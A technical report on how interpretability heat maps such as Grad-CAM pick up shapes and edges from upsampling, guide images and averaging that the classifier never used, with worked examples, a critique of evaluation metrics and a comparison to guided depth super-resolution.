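# How interpretability tools add structure the model never used, and how to detect it

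## What does an attribution map show, and where can its shapes come from?

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. For image models, its most familiar product is the heat map, which overlays the input photograph with colour, usually red where the pixels mattered most to the output and blue where they mattered little. Researchers use heat maps to debug models and to argue that a model deserves trust. The colours form shapes, which people read as a description of what the model did. That reading is often fair, but a shape can also come from the photograph itself or from the software that draws the map.

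*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a typical pair of maps for a photograph of a dog and a cat. The maps are meant to show which parts of the photograph led an image-recognition network to the label "tiger cat". The first is a soft blob that covers the cat and leaves out the dog. The second combines the blob with a finer-grained method and looks almost like a drawing of the cat, with stripes, eyes and pointed ears. It is easy to conclude from the drawing that the network recognised the cat by its stripes and ears. For that to be right, the network's score for "tiger cat" must depend on those features, so that painting over the stripes would lower it, and the lines must appear in the map because of that dependence. If the score had depended on the background instead, the same procedure should have drawn the background.

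### From class score to heat map

The network in this example is a classifier. It takes an image and returns a number, called a class score, for each category on a fixed list. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually work on the scores instead of the probabilities, because a lower score for "dog" can by itself raise the probability of "cat", as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

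An attribution map is a picture or list that scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. The model computes that output from the image through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers, called its activations, from the previous layer's numbers. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern, perhaps fur or a curved edge, matches at each position.

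The simplest kind is the gradient map. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as one long list of pixel values, $w_c$ a list of weights for class $c$, and $b_c$ a constant. In such a model the size of a weight directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nowhere near linear, but close to any one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels:

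$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives a hypothetical example in which raising one pixel's red value from 232 to 233, with everything else unchanged, lowers the cat score from 96.5 to 96.4 percent. That rate of change is the pixel's gradient. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all pixels at once. They exactly describe the effect of tiny changes to one pixel at a time, but they don't show what would happen if the cat's whole ear disappeared.

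Grad-CAM, the method behind the blob on the cat, takes its gradients at a late layer and not at the pixels:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the class and $y^c$ is its score before softmax. $A^k$ is channel $k$ of the chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one, and $A_{ij}^k$ is its activation at row $i$ and column $j$. $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The first formula averages the gradient over all positions to give each channel a single weight, $\alpha_k^c$. The second multiplies each channel by its weight and sums the results. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the evidence in favour of the class. The result, $L^c$, is a grid of scores with the same height and width as the layer.

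Because of this averaging, Grad-CAM can highlight positions that have no effect on the class score. Suppose one channel on a two-by-two grid has activation 3 in the upper left, 2 in the lower left and 0 elsewhere, and the class score is the sum of the upper row. The gradient is 1 at both upper positions and 0 at both lower ones, so its average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by this average, which gives 1.5 for the upper left and 1.0 for the lower left, even though the lower left doesn't affect the score.

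### Forty-nine scores for fifty thousand pixels

The grid $L^c$ is a coarse map, meaning an attribution map at the resolution the method computed. For the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid of a typical convolutional network is 7 by 7 or 14 by 14. A 7 by 7 map has 49 scores for the image's 50,176 pixels, so all the pixels in each 32 by 32 block, here called a cell, share one score.

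A cat's ear 20 pixels wide can fit inside one cell of the coarse map. If that cell scores high, the cause may be the ear, the fur below it or the wall behind it, and the coarse map can't distinguish them. Any contour finer than the grid must come from a later step, most likely upsampling, which enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. In *Attribution Upsampling should Redistribute, Not Interpolate*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) constrained a network so that they knew in advance which pixels mattered. A square, a triangle and a circle still produced identical enlarged maps.

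Earlier layers have finer grids. A 56 by 56 grid has 3,136 scores, each covering only 4 by 4 pixels. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes activations in these layers as following edges and textures. The resulting maps are noisy and less specific to any particular class, because cats and dogs, for instance, both have edges.

Enlarging the map assumes that each score belongs to the block of pixels directly beneath it. But an activation in a late layer depends on its whole receptive field, the region of the image from which information can reach it, and in a deep network that region is much larger than that block. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore call the enlargement "not theoretically justified". They add that the enlarged maps still do fairly well in tests of whether they highlight what matters, and that the clear failures tend to be artificial cases. So the blob on the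 cat is probably in roughly the right place, but its border is much weaker evidence.

Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, have the same gap for a different reason. They cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 tokens (14 by 14) with 16-pixel patches, and 49 with 32-pixel patches. To make a heat map, an analyst scores the tokens and arranges the scores in the order of the patches. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this layout is only for display and does not show that the transformer keeps a spatial grid inside. The transformer's layers repeatedly mix information across all tokens, so a late token may carry little that is specific to its own patch.

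A transformer also has no single obvious layer output to use as $A^k$. Wall and colleagues list six candidates within one transformer block, and each gives the map a different meaning. They found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Most do not fully specify how, so readers cannot tell what the colours measure.

### Where a shape can come from

Ideally, the shapes in an attribution map come from the learned weights. If training produced a channel that responds to pointed ears, and the "tiger cat" score rises with that channel's activation, the map will be bright around the ears. A network with different weights would produce a different map.

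A network's architecture can itself create a pattern in an attribution map. Mucsányi and colleagues describe DeepLab, whose filters sample the image at spaced-out points. Its class activation maps look like checkerboards even when the object sits in one place, because the pattern follows the receptive fields. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) treat architecture as a prior, a set of assumptions that shapes the result before any learning. The checkerboard does come from the network, but it doesn't help a viewer who wants to know what the network learned about the object.

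Shapes in the map can also come from the input. Several methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the result is zero wherever a pixel is zero, whatever the gradient. A white digit on a black background will therefore reappear in such a map under almost any weights. Adebayo and colleagues found that some attribution maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

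The enlargement step also adds shape, because ordinary interpolation blends neighbouring scores according to distance. This blending turns a few square cells into a smooth, rounded hill.

Finally, a second model or algorithm may redraw the map. Simonyan and colleagues did this in 2013 for a contest in locating objects. Their gradient maps tended to highlight only the most distinctive part of an animal, so they gave a colour-segmentation program the brightest 5 percent of pixels as samples of the animal and the dimmest 30 percent as samples of background. The program returned a mask of the object with borders that followed colour changes in the photograph. This is a sensible way to find animals, and they did not present the masks as explanations. A heat map with the same borders would wrongly suggest that the classifier had found the animal's outline, which came from the segmentation program.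 Newer tools apply guided refinement, which uses another image, usually the model's own input, to determine where the edges of the map fall.

In this report, imported structure means an edge, shape or statement in a tool's output that does not come from the computation the tool is meant to explain. Imported structure can still be in the right place. For example, a border copied from the photograph may coincide with an edge that the class score depends on. But the border would have appeared even if the score did not depend on that edge, so its presence is not evidence of the dependence.

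### What it means for the model to have used something

Attribution maps can mislead largely because they look right, as when the map for a picture of a cat outlines the cat. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They imagine a tool for text models that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with the tool because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

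Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only its plausibility. Someone who could tell by eye whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. For example, a map might be quite faithful about which animal mattered but barely faithful about the animal's outline.

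We say here that a model never used a structure if changing the structure would not change the output. But if either ear is enough for the label, painting over one may change nothing, even though the score would fall sharply without both. A network can also depend on parts of an outline without depending on the whole. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely mostly on local shape. This is consistent with a network using the curve of an ear, but it doesn't support the idea that the network uses the complete silhouette.

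Nobody knows in advance which pixels an ordinary network ignores, so in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that they knew ignored part of the image. They took a standard convolutional design with a final grid of 14 by 14 and permanently set to zero every connection from the grid's lowest nine rows to the rest of the network. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 percent of the image, therefore cannot influence any class score. The network's top five guesses still included the right label for 87.0 percent of test images, compared with 90.4 percent without the cut.

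They then gave it two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the dead strip. Grad-CAM also highlighted the animal in the strip. The strip held about 22 percent of the map's total strength (the square root of the summed squares), compared with 49 percent for a uniform map. Six related methods also marked the strip, with averages between 18.5 and 55.8 percent.

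The averaging shown in the two-by-two example causes this error. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies gradient and activation position by position, without averaging first, and it left the strip completely dark. But its maps were blank over 61 percent of the image, including a broad band above the strip. That band does affect the output, because the upper grid cells draw on pixels far below their own blocks. The averaging error does not occur in every network. In designs such as ResNet-50, the last grid feeds into a plain average followed by a linear step. Mucsányi and colleagues derive that the gradient in these designs is the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing.

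A dead strip is unused in the strongest sense because its content never reaches the part of the network that produces the output. More often, a network detects an edge, in that some activations reliably respond to it, but the output does not depend on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a network represents from information that its later computations use.

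Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured decodability and causal effect separately in a vision transformer they trained to count black squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a simple linear readout could recover the total count from a single object's token with more than 90 percent accuracy. But when they copied such a token from an image with two objects into the network's run on an image with one, the answer stayed at one. In the middle layers, the readout did poorly, yet copying a token changed the answer from one to two. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, though all were simple synthetic scenes and all the runs used one trained network. A heat map based on those final-layer tokens could mark every object correctly without showing anything the answer depended on.

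## What does enlarging a coarse heat map add to it?

In a coarse 7 by 7 map, each score covers a cell of 32 by 32 pixels, so software must turn each score into 1,024 pixel values to draw the map at the size of the photograph. It does this with a fixed rule, usually one from image processing, where the aim is to make a small photograph look natural at a larger size. The network has already run and plays no part in this step, since the rule uses only the coarse scores.

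### Three rules for filling in the pixels

Nearest-neighbour enlargement gives every pixel the score of the cell it falls in, which produces a mosaic of flat squares. The borders between the squares come from the grid, but few people would mistake them for the outline of an ear because the grid pattern is easy to recognise.

Bilinear enlargement is the usual choice for heat maps. It places each score at the centre of its cell and fills in the values between centres along straight lines. For example, a row of three cells with scores 0, 1 and 0 can be enlarged fourfold, so that each cell becomes four pixels wide. The first pixel of the middle cell is three-eighths of a cell from that cell's centre and five-eighths from the centre of the cell to its left. The closer centre counts for more, so the pixel gets 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.625. The next pixel is closer to the middle cell's centre and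 gets 0.875.

| Rule | Left cell (score 0) | Middle cell (score 1) | Right cell (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Bilinear | 0, 0, 0.125, 0.375 | 0.625, 0.875, 0.875, 0.625 | 0.375, 0.125, 0, 0 |
| Bicubic | −0.07, −0.05, 0.09, 0.39 | 0.73, 0.96, 0.96, 0.73 | 0.39, 0.09, −0.05, −0.07 |

The bilinear and nearest-neighbour pixels both add up to 4, but in the bilinear version the middle cell holds only 3. A quarter of the total score has moved into cells that had none. In a real map the score also spreads vertically, so an isolated bright cell keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, and its eight neighbours receive the other 44 percent. These shares are the same whether the map is enlarged 4 times or 32 times.

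Bilinear enlargement also turns a cell's single score into a gradual peak. In the table, the middle cell is brightest at its centre only because of the interpolation rule, but a viewer may well assume that whatever lies there mattered most. Interpolation also makes the map smooth. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that maps from deeper layers look smoother, as one would expect when the software starts from a smaller grid.

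Bicubic enlargement fits a curve through four cells in each direction instead of a straight line through two. To keep edges crisp, it gives the outer cells small negative weights. This is why the outermost pixels in the table fall below zero, although no score in the coarse map does. On the bright side of an edge, the same weights push values too high, so a row with scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 produces a pixel of 1.07. These ripples are called ringing. The numbers here are for the standard cubic rule with its parameter at −0.5; some software uses −0.75, which produces stronger ringing. Colouring can make the ripples more visible. If the software stretches the map so that its lowest value becomes black, the −0.07 in the table is drawn as black, and a pixel whose value should be zero appears at 7 percent of full brightness.

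*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) uses Grad-CAM on a 14 by 14 grid to show which part of a hand a classifier relied on. Each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and the paper concludes that the maps can identify the region of the hand but not the boundaries of individual fingers.

### Sharing out a score instead of smoothing it

Buono and colleagues argue that interpolation is the wrong kind of operation for an attribution map. In their view a score is an amount that belongs to a cell, and enlargement should decide how the cell's pixels share it. They divide the image into segments, give each segment a score between 0 and 1 for how much it matters to the network, and ask four things of any enlargement:

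- Completeness: the pixels of a cell add up to the cell's original total.
- Monotonicity: within a cell, a pixel in a higher-scoring segment gets at least as much as a pixel in a lower-scoring one.
- Constant strength: a given difference between two segment scores has the same effect on the shares whether both scores are high or both are low.
- Locality: a pixel's value depends only on the total and the segment scores in its own cell.

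They prove that bilinear and bicubic enlargement break completeness, monotonicity and locality. The one-row example already shows two of these failures, since some score spreads out of the middle cell and the pixels of an empty cell depend on the neighboring cell's score. The proof for monotonicity relies on the fact that interpolation doesn't use segment scores. Whenever interpolation gives two pixels in a cell different values, some choice of segment scores will contradict them. This proof is valid, but it mostly shows that the monotonicity requirement presupposes a second source of information.

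A second source is still needed to distinguish shapes that give the same coarse map. In the demonstration, a square, a triangle and a circle gave the same enlarged map because they had the same 49 scores. Any fixed rule that uses only those scores must return the same picture for all three, so replacing bilinear enlargement with a more sophisticated rule would not help.

Buono and colleagues take it from the segment scores. Their formula is

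$$\tilde A(x) = M_k\,\frac{e^{s(x)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_{y \in N_k} e^{s(y)/\varepsilon}}$$

where $\tilde A(x)$ is the new value of pixel $x$, $N_k$ is the set of pixels in its cell, $M_k$ is the cell's total, and $s(x)$ is the score of the segment that contains the pixel. The constant $\varepsilon$ controls how sharply the formula favours high-scoring segments. In the experiments with simple shapes it is 0.1.

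The middle cell of the example has a total of 4. If its two left pixels belong to a segment that scores 0.9 and its two right pixels to one that scores 0.5, the formula gives the left pixels about 1.96 each and the right pixels about 0.04 each. The gap of 0.4 between the segments' scores becomes a contrast of about 55 to 1, which looks like a hard edge on screen. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.4, the contrast would be less than 3 to 1.

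The argument for this formula assumes that doubling a cell's total doubles every pixel's share. Locality then implies that the ratio between two pixels' shares depends only on their two segment scores, a condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding monotonicity makes each share proportional to some increasing function of the segment score, and completeness determines the denominator. Constant strength requires that function to be exponential, because no other continuous function multiplies the share by a fixed factor whenever the score rises by a fixed amount. The formula is therefore unique once the segments and their scores are given, but the argument doesn't establish how good those segments and scores are.

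### Who draws the new edges?

A segmentation program first outlines segments in the image. The method then masks one segment at a time, fills the hole, runs the network on the altered image and uses the result to score that segment. Where scores change sharply from one place to the next, the program divides the segments more finely, and the process repeats.

The network therefore influences which borders appear in the map, but the segmenter determines where they can run. Two neighbouring segments with equal scores get equal shares within a cell, so the border between them disappears. A border stands out only if masking one side affected the network more than masking the other. Suppose the segmenter outlines the whole cat, but the class score depends only on a patch of fur on its back. Masking the cat removes the fur and lowers the score, so the map gets a sharp edge along the ears and tail.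 A finer division could correct this, but only along outlines the segmenter provides.

Buono and colleagues want the borders to "emerge from the model's own reasoning", but they correctly note in their supplement that the formal guarantees are "independent of how S is obtained", where S is the set of segments. Completeness, monotonicity, constant strength and locality would all hold even for outlines traced from a different photograph. These guarantees describe how values are shared out, so they can't show whether an edge reflects anything the network computed. The contrast across an edge does carry information from the network, but the edge's position is imported structure, because the segmenter takes it from the input image.

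Locality also has a weakness, because the proofs treat each cell as the whole receptive field of its score, but in a deep network the receptive field extends beyond the cell. Confining the score to the cell therefore imposes a boundary that the network doesn't have.

Completeness is also less compelling for Grad-CAM than for some other methods. Buono and colleagues model it on attribution methods whose scores add up to a change in the model's output. For those methods, losing part of the total means losing part of the explanation. Grad-CAM averages its gradients and discards negative values, and the sum of its scores generally has no specific meaning.

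To check the method against known answers, they generated 2,000 greyscale images, each with one centred circle, triangle or square, and trained small networks to name the shape. A penalty during training discouraged the networks from responding to the background. They treated the whole visible shape as the right answer and measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the shape, divided by the total area the two cover. For the convolutional network, overlap was 0.75 with nearest-neighbour enlargement, 0.79 with bilinear enlargement and 0.86 with redistribution. A version of redistribution with perfect information reached 0.96. They describe that information as the true segment scores in the main text but as the true outlines in the supplement. If it was the outlines, the 0.96 mainly shows that the method can reproduce an outline it is given.

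The larger problem is that the right answer in these images is the same as the visible outline, so a program that traced the shape without using the network would score almost perfectly. The training penalty also did not force a network to use the entire shape, and corners may be enough to distinguish a triangle from a circle. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that annotations on photographs show where an object is, which may not match the evidence a model relies on. The experiment does show that redistribution puts more of the score on the object, but the result would have been much the same if every edge had been copied from the image. A better test would use a network that depends on a region without a visible border, such as the one with the dead strip.

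### Do the large Infidelity gains measure better maps?

On ordinary networks nobody knows the right answer, so Buono and colleagues rely on a measure called Infidelity. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced it. It treats the attribution map as a forecast of how much the model's output will change when someone alters the input, and it averages the squared error of that forecast:

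$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the image, $\Phi$ the map and $I$ a random alteration, such as blacking out a small square. The product $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the sum, over all pixels, of the alteration at each pixel times the map's score there. Lower values of the metric are better.

Buono and colleagues report a lower Infidelity with redistribution (114,000) than with bilinear enlargement (6.91 million) for Grad-CAM maps of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the reported improvement ranges from about sixfold to about 12,000-fold.

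Because Infidelity compares the forecast with the actual change in the model's output, the units of the map matter. If blacking out a square lowers the class score by 2, a map that forecasts a drop of 2 has a squared error of zero. Multiplying every score in that map by 1,000 leaves it looking the same on screen, since the colours show relative scores, but it now forecasts a drop of 2,000 and its squared error is nearly 4 million. A blank map, which forecasts no change, has a squared error of 4.

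The published Infidelity scores are odd. A score of 114,000 corresponds to a typical forecasting error of about 340, and 6.91 million to one of about 2,600. Class scores in networks like VGG16 seldom exceed a few tens, so blacking out part of an image cannot change them by hundreds. A completely blank map would almost certainly have scored better than both methods. Most of the error must come from maps whose values are far too large for the output they should forecast.

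Yeh and colleagues had guarded against this. Before computing Infidelity they multiplied each map by the constant that suited it best, and their values for ImageNet lay between 0.04 and 0.25. The documentation of Captum, a software library for attribution methods, gives the constant in Captum's *Metrics*:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[I^{\top}\Phi\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(I^{\top}\Phi)^2\big]}$$

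This is the ordinary least-squares multiplier. With this correction, multiplying every value in a map by a thousand doesn't change its Infidelity, and no map can score worse than a blank one. Captum leaves the correction off by default. Buono and colleagues used another library, Quantus, whose documentation also lists map normalization as off by default.

A second comparison in their supplement gives an average Infidelity of 1,384 for bilinear Grad-CAM on ImageNet across the same three networks. The three values in the main comparison average about 92 million. A difference this large for the same method, dataset and networks suggests that the two calculations used different units, which strengthens the suspicion that scale matters.

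Redistribution may still do better in any units, but conserving each cell's total doesn't explain the gain. Buono and colleagues attribute the advantage to this property, which they call completeness, arguing that interpolation leaks score at every cell border and that squaring magnifies the damage. But nearest-neighbour enlargement leaks nothing. It satisfies completeness and locality, and even monotonicity as they state it, because all pixels in a cell are equal. Yet in their own results its Infidelity is slightly worse than bilinear's in all nine combinations, at 7.15 million for VGG16 on ImageNet. A variant of their method that deliberately moves score between cells also does about as well as the strict version.

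Scale could produce part of the gap. If the software rescales each enlarged map so that its brightest pixel is 1, a map concentrated on a few pixels has a smaller total than a diffuse one and forecasts smaller changes. When all forecasts are far too large, smaller ones score better, wherever the bright pixels are. Redistribution makes maps more concentrated, so it could improve their scores in this way. Recomputing the nine results with $\beta$ would show how much of the gap remains.

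Some of it probably would, because redistribution also does better on measures for which units don't matter. One of them, pixel flipping, removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and tracks how the output falls, so it uses only the order of the scores. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the result is 0.60 with bilinear enlargement and below 0.30 with redistribution (lower is again better). This is fairly good evidence that the redistributed maps rank pixels better, though *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that such measures depend on choices like the size of the removed pieces and what replaces them.

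But the comparison was uneven. Bilinear enlargement received only the coarse scores, while redistribution also received the results of masking many parts of the same image and running the same network on each version. The measures also work by altering the image and rerunning the network, so a map that already incorporates masking results should do well on them. A fairer comparison would include a map of the segment scores alone, without Grad-CAM. If that map did equally well, the improvement would come from adding a second attribution method, and the way of enlarging the first would hardly matter.

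### Errors that exist before enlargement

The coarse map can be wrong even before it is enlarged, although everything so far has assumed it is correct. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a network in which a strip at the bottom of the image cannot affect any class score. They show the raw 14 by 14 grid next to the finished heat map, and cells in that strip are already lit in the raw grid, so leakage between cells during enlargement cannot be the cause.

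This happens because Grad-CAM uses averaging, as in the two-by-two example, to give each channel one weight for the whole image. A channel that detects fur gets its weight from the five connected rows at the top of the grid, but Grad-CAM applies that weight to the nine disconnected rows as well. Fur in the bottom row therefore scores as high as fur with the same activation in the top row.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also lit up the strip, although neither uses gradients. Score-CAM shows the network only the parts of the image where a channel is active, and weights the channel by the resulting class score. Ablation-CAM sets a channel to zero and measures how far the class score falls. Both put about a fifth of the map's strength in the strip, roughly the same as Grad-CAM. Like Grad-CAM, they give each channel a single weight. A finer grid would not help either, since the same weight would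 apply to every position on it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of the result for an untrained network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position is at least a positive constant times the overall brightness of the image patch there. The same bound applies in both halves of the image, so in this setting the map responds to bright patches whether or not the output depends on them. A positive expected score alone would not show this, because Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, which makes the average positive unless every value is zero. The theorem covers only the random starting state, so the evidence about real networks comes from the experiment with the trained one.

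Better enlargement cannot repair such an error, and the completeness requirement would preserve it. Masking a segment that lies wholly inside the dead strip doesn't change the output, so all such segments get the same score. The formula then spreads each lit cell's total evenly, which leaves the false score where it was. A segment that extends from the live area into the strip produces a worse error. It gets a high score because of its upper part, and the formula then draws its lower part with a crisp outline, even though no pixel there can influence the output.

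Buono and colleagues recognise that the coarse map may be wrong, so one variant of their method moves score between cells, giving more of the total to cells that contain high-scoring segments. This variant would probably remove much of the false score in the dead strip. But the result would no longer be an enlargement of the Grad-CAM map, because the masking results would have overridden its cell scores.

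HiResCAM avoids the false score, but it also blanks the band above the strip, which the network does use. Enlarging the map makes this second error slightly smaller. HiResCAM gives zero to all nine disconnected rows of the grid, which lie over pixel rows 81 to 224, but the blank area in the finished map begins at row 89. Bilinear enlargement spreads scores by half a cell, or eight pixel rows, so some score leaked onto rows 81 to 88, which the network does use and which a rule enforcing locality would have left blank.

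## What happens when the input image decides where the edges go?

Interpolation uses only the coarse scores, so it can't locate an edge inside a cell. Guided refinement takes such edges from a second image, the guide, which is usually the photograph that the model classified. The method assumes that nearby pixels of similar colour should have similar scores. The enlarged map then has sharp borders along the cat's ears and tail, where interpolation would have made the scores change gradually.

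### Averaging by distance and colour

Joint bilateral upsampling, which Kopf and colleagues published in 2007, is the classic method of this kind. It makes each fine pixel an average of nearby coarse scores. A score counts for more if its cell is close to the pixel, and if the guide looks similar in both places. With $S$ for the coarse scores, the formula that Chambon, Couairon and colleagues (2025), in *NAF*, give is

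$$F_p = \frac{1}{Z(p)} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \exp\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2} - \frac{\|G_p-G_q\|^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right) S_q$$

Here $F_p$ is the new score of pixel $p$, $S_q$ is the score of cell $q$, and $N(p)$ is the set of cells near the pixel. $G_p$ and $G_q$ are the guide's colours at the pixel and the cell. Dividing by $Z(p)$, the sum of the weights, makes the result an average. The widths $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_r$ control how quickly a weight falls with distance and with difference in colour, respectively.

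Suppose a row has two cells, each four pixels wide, with coarse scores of 0 and 1. The photograph is dark (0) for the first six pixels and bright (1) for the last two, so its only edge runs through the middle of the second cell. The formula needs one guide value per cell, and averaging the pixels gives 0 for the first cell and 0.5 for the second. In this example, $\sigma_r$ is 0.25 and both cells have equal distance weights, so only colour affects their relative weights.

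A dark pixel in the second cell matches the first cell's guide value exactly, so the first cell's score gets a weight of 1. The pixel differs from its own cell's guide value by 0.5, so that cell's score gets a weight of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. The pixel's new score is 0.135 / 1.135, or about 0.12. For a bright pixel in the same cell, the weights are about 0.0003 and 0.135, and the new score rounds to 1.00.

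| | First cell (score 0) | Second cell (score 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with one edge | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Enlarged map | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.12, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Photograph with stripes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Enlarged map | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.12, 1.00, 0.12, 1.00 |

In the coarse map, the step from low to high lies on the border between the cells. In the enlarged map, it lies two pixels further right, where the photograph turns bright. The model produced one score for the whole second cell, and nobody measured which half was responsible for it. If the photograph has stripes there instead, the enlarged map has stripes too, even though the coarse scores are the same.

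The sharpness of the new edge depends partly on $\sigma_r$. At 0.5, the dark and bright pixels in the second cell get 0.38 and 0.82 instead of 0.12 and 1.00. The method also doesn't preserve the coarse scores. In the table, the second cell's average drops from 1 to 0.56, and the first cell gains a score it didn't have.

Each new score is an average of the coarse scores around it, so it can't fall outside their range. If both cells had scored 1, every pixel would get 1, even if the photograph were striped. The guide can therefore move a transition or split it into several, but it can't create contrast where the coarse map is flat. It can still mislead viewers, because a heat map has transitions all around its highlighted region, where viewers look for an outline.

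### The same coarse map gives the same picture

Joint bilateral upsampling computes the enlarged map as $F = W(I)\,S$, where $S$ is the coarse map of scores and $W(I)$ is a table of weights that depends only on the photograph $I$. Two models with the same coarse map for a photograph therefore get the same enlarged map, even if they used different details within a cell.

Suppose the bright half of the second cell shows a cat's ear and the dark half shows a wall. One classifier relies on the ear and another on the wall, but both produce coarse scores of 0 and 1, so both enlarged maps highlight the ear. The map is correct for the first classifier but highlights the wrong half for the second, and a viewer can't tell from the map which case applies. Learning better weights from data doesn't help if the weights still depend only on the photograph.

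Guidance also makes an existing problem harder to notice. In Buono and colleagues' demonstration, interpolation turned the square, the triangle and the circle into the same blob, which was at least visibly vague. Joint bilateral upsampling would draw something close to each original shape, because the three input images differ, and the result would look like a success.

The same applies to scores that are wrong from the start. In the network with the dead strip, a guided refinement would trim Grad-CAM's false score to the outline of the animal in that strip, making the error more convincing.

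### Texture copying in depth images

Engineers know this fault from depth imaging. Each pixel in a depth map stores the distance to the nearest surface. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Guided Depth Map Super-resolution* that a consumer depth sensor records only about 200,000 pixels, while a phone camera can record 40 million. The phone's photograph can help sharpen the depth map because a chair usually differs from the wall behind it in both distance and colour.

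Most methods assume that edges in depth and edges in the photograph coincide. Where they don't, the photograph's pattern appears in the depth map, an error researchers call texture copying. *WAVE* (Nasir, Liu and Mian, 2026) lists textures, colour gradients, shadows and changes in lighting as causes of false depth edges. For example, when a striped rug lies on a flat floor that recedes from the camera, the coarse depths differ from cell to cell, so a guided method can turn the stripes into ridges.

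The guided filter, another standard method, shows the mechanism especially clearly. Within a small window $k$ it assumes that the output is a linear function of the guide, $F_p = a_k G_p + b_k$, and it chooses $a_k$ and $b_k$ to fit the depth data. As Zhong and colleagues point out, it follows that

$$\nabla F_p = a_k \nabla G_p$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for the change from one pixel to the next. Within a window, the output changes wherever the guide changes, in proportion to a single number, $a_k$. If the window contains both the edge of a table and the pattern on a tablecloth, the $a_k$ that transfers the table's edge also transfers the pattern.

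Many remedies use the coarse depth map to decide which edges to trust. One adds a third term to the joint bilateral weights, so that cells with different depths count for less. Another transfers only structures that appear in both images. Zhong and colleagues report that one version of the three-term method gives sharp edges at small enlargements but gets worse at large ones, probably because a very coarse map has little detail to check the photograph against.

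Researchers are still working on texture copying. Nasir and colleagues split the photograph into bands of coarse structure and fine detail before any learning, then use features from a separate image model to control which fine detail gets through. At 32-fold enlargement on a standard set of indoor scenes, their root-mean-square error is 7.90, against 9.03 for the next-best method. Drawing a 7 by 7 heat map over a 224 by 224 photograph is also a 32-fold enlargement, so heat maps fall at the least favourable end of this range of enlargements.

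Researchers can check the fine detail in an enlarged depth map, which is a large advantage over heat maps. *Guided Super-Resolution as Pixel-to-Pixel Transformation* (de Lutio, D'Aronco and colleagues, 2019) treats each coarse depth as the average of the fine depths beneath it. Many fine maps have the same averages, since at 32-fold enlargement each average is one equation for 1,024 unknown pixels. But a better sensor can measure the fine depths, so researchers can count how often a method guessed wrong. The coarse scores in a Grad-CAM map aren't averages of finer scores in the network, so there are no true fine values to measure.

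### What learned upsamplers take from the photograph and the model

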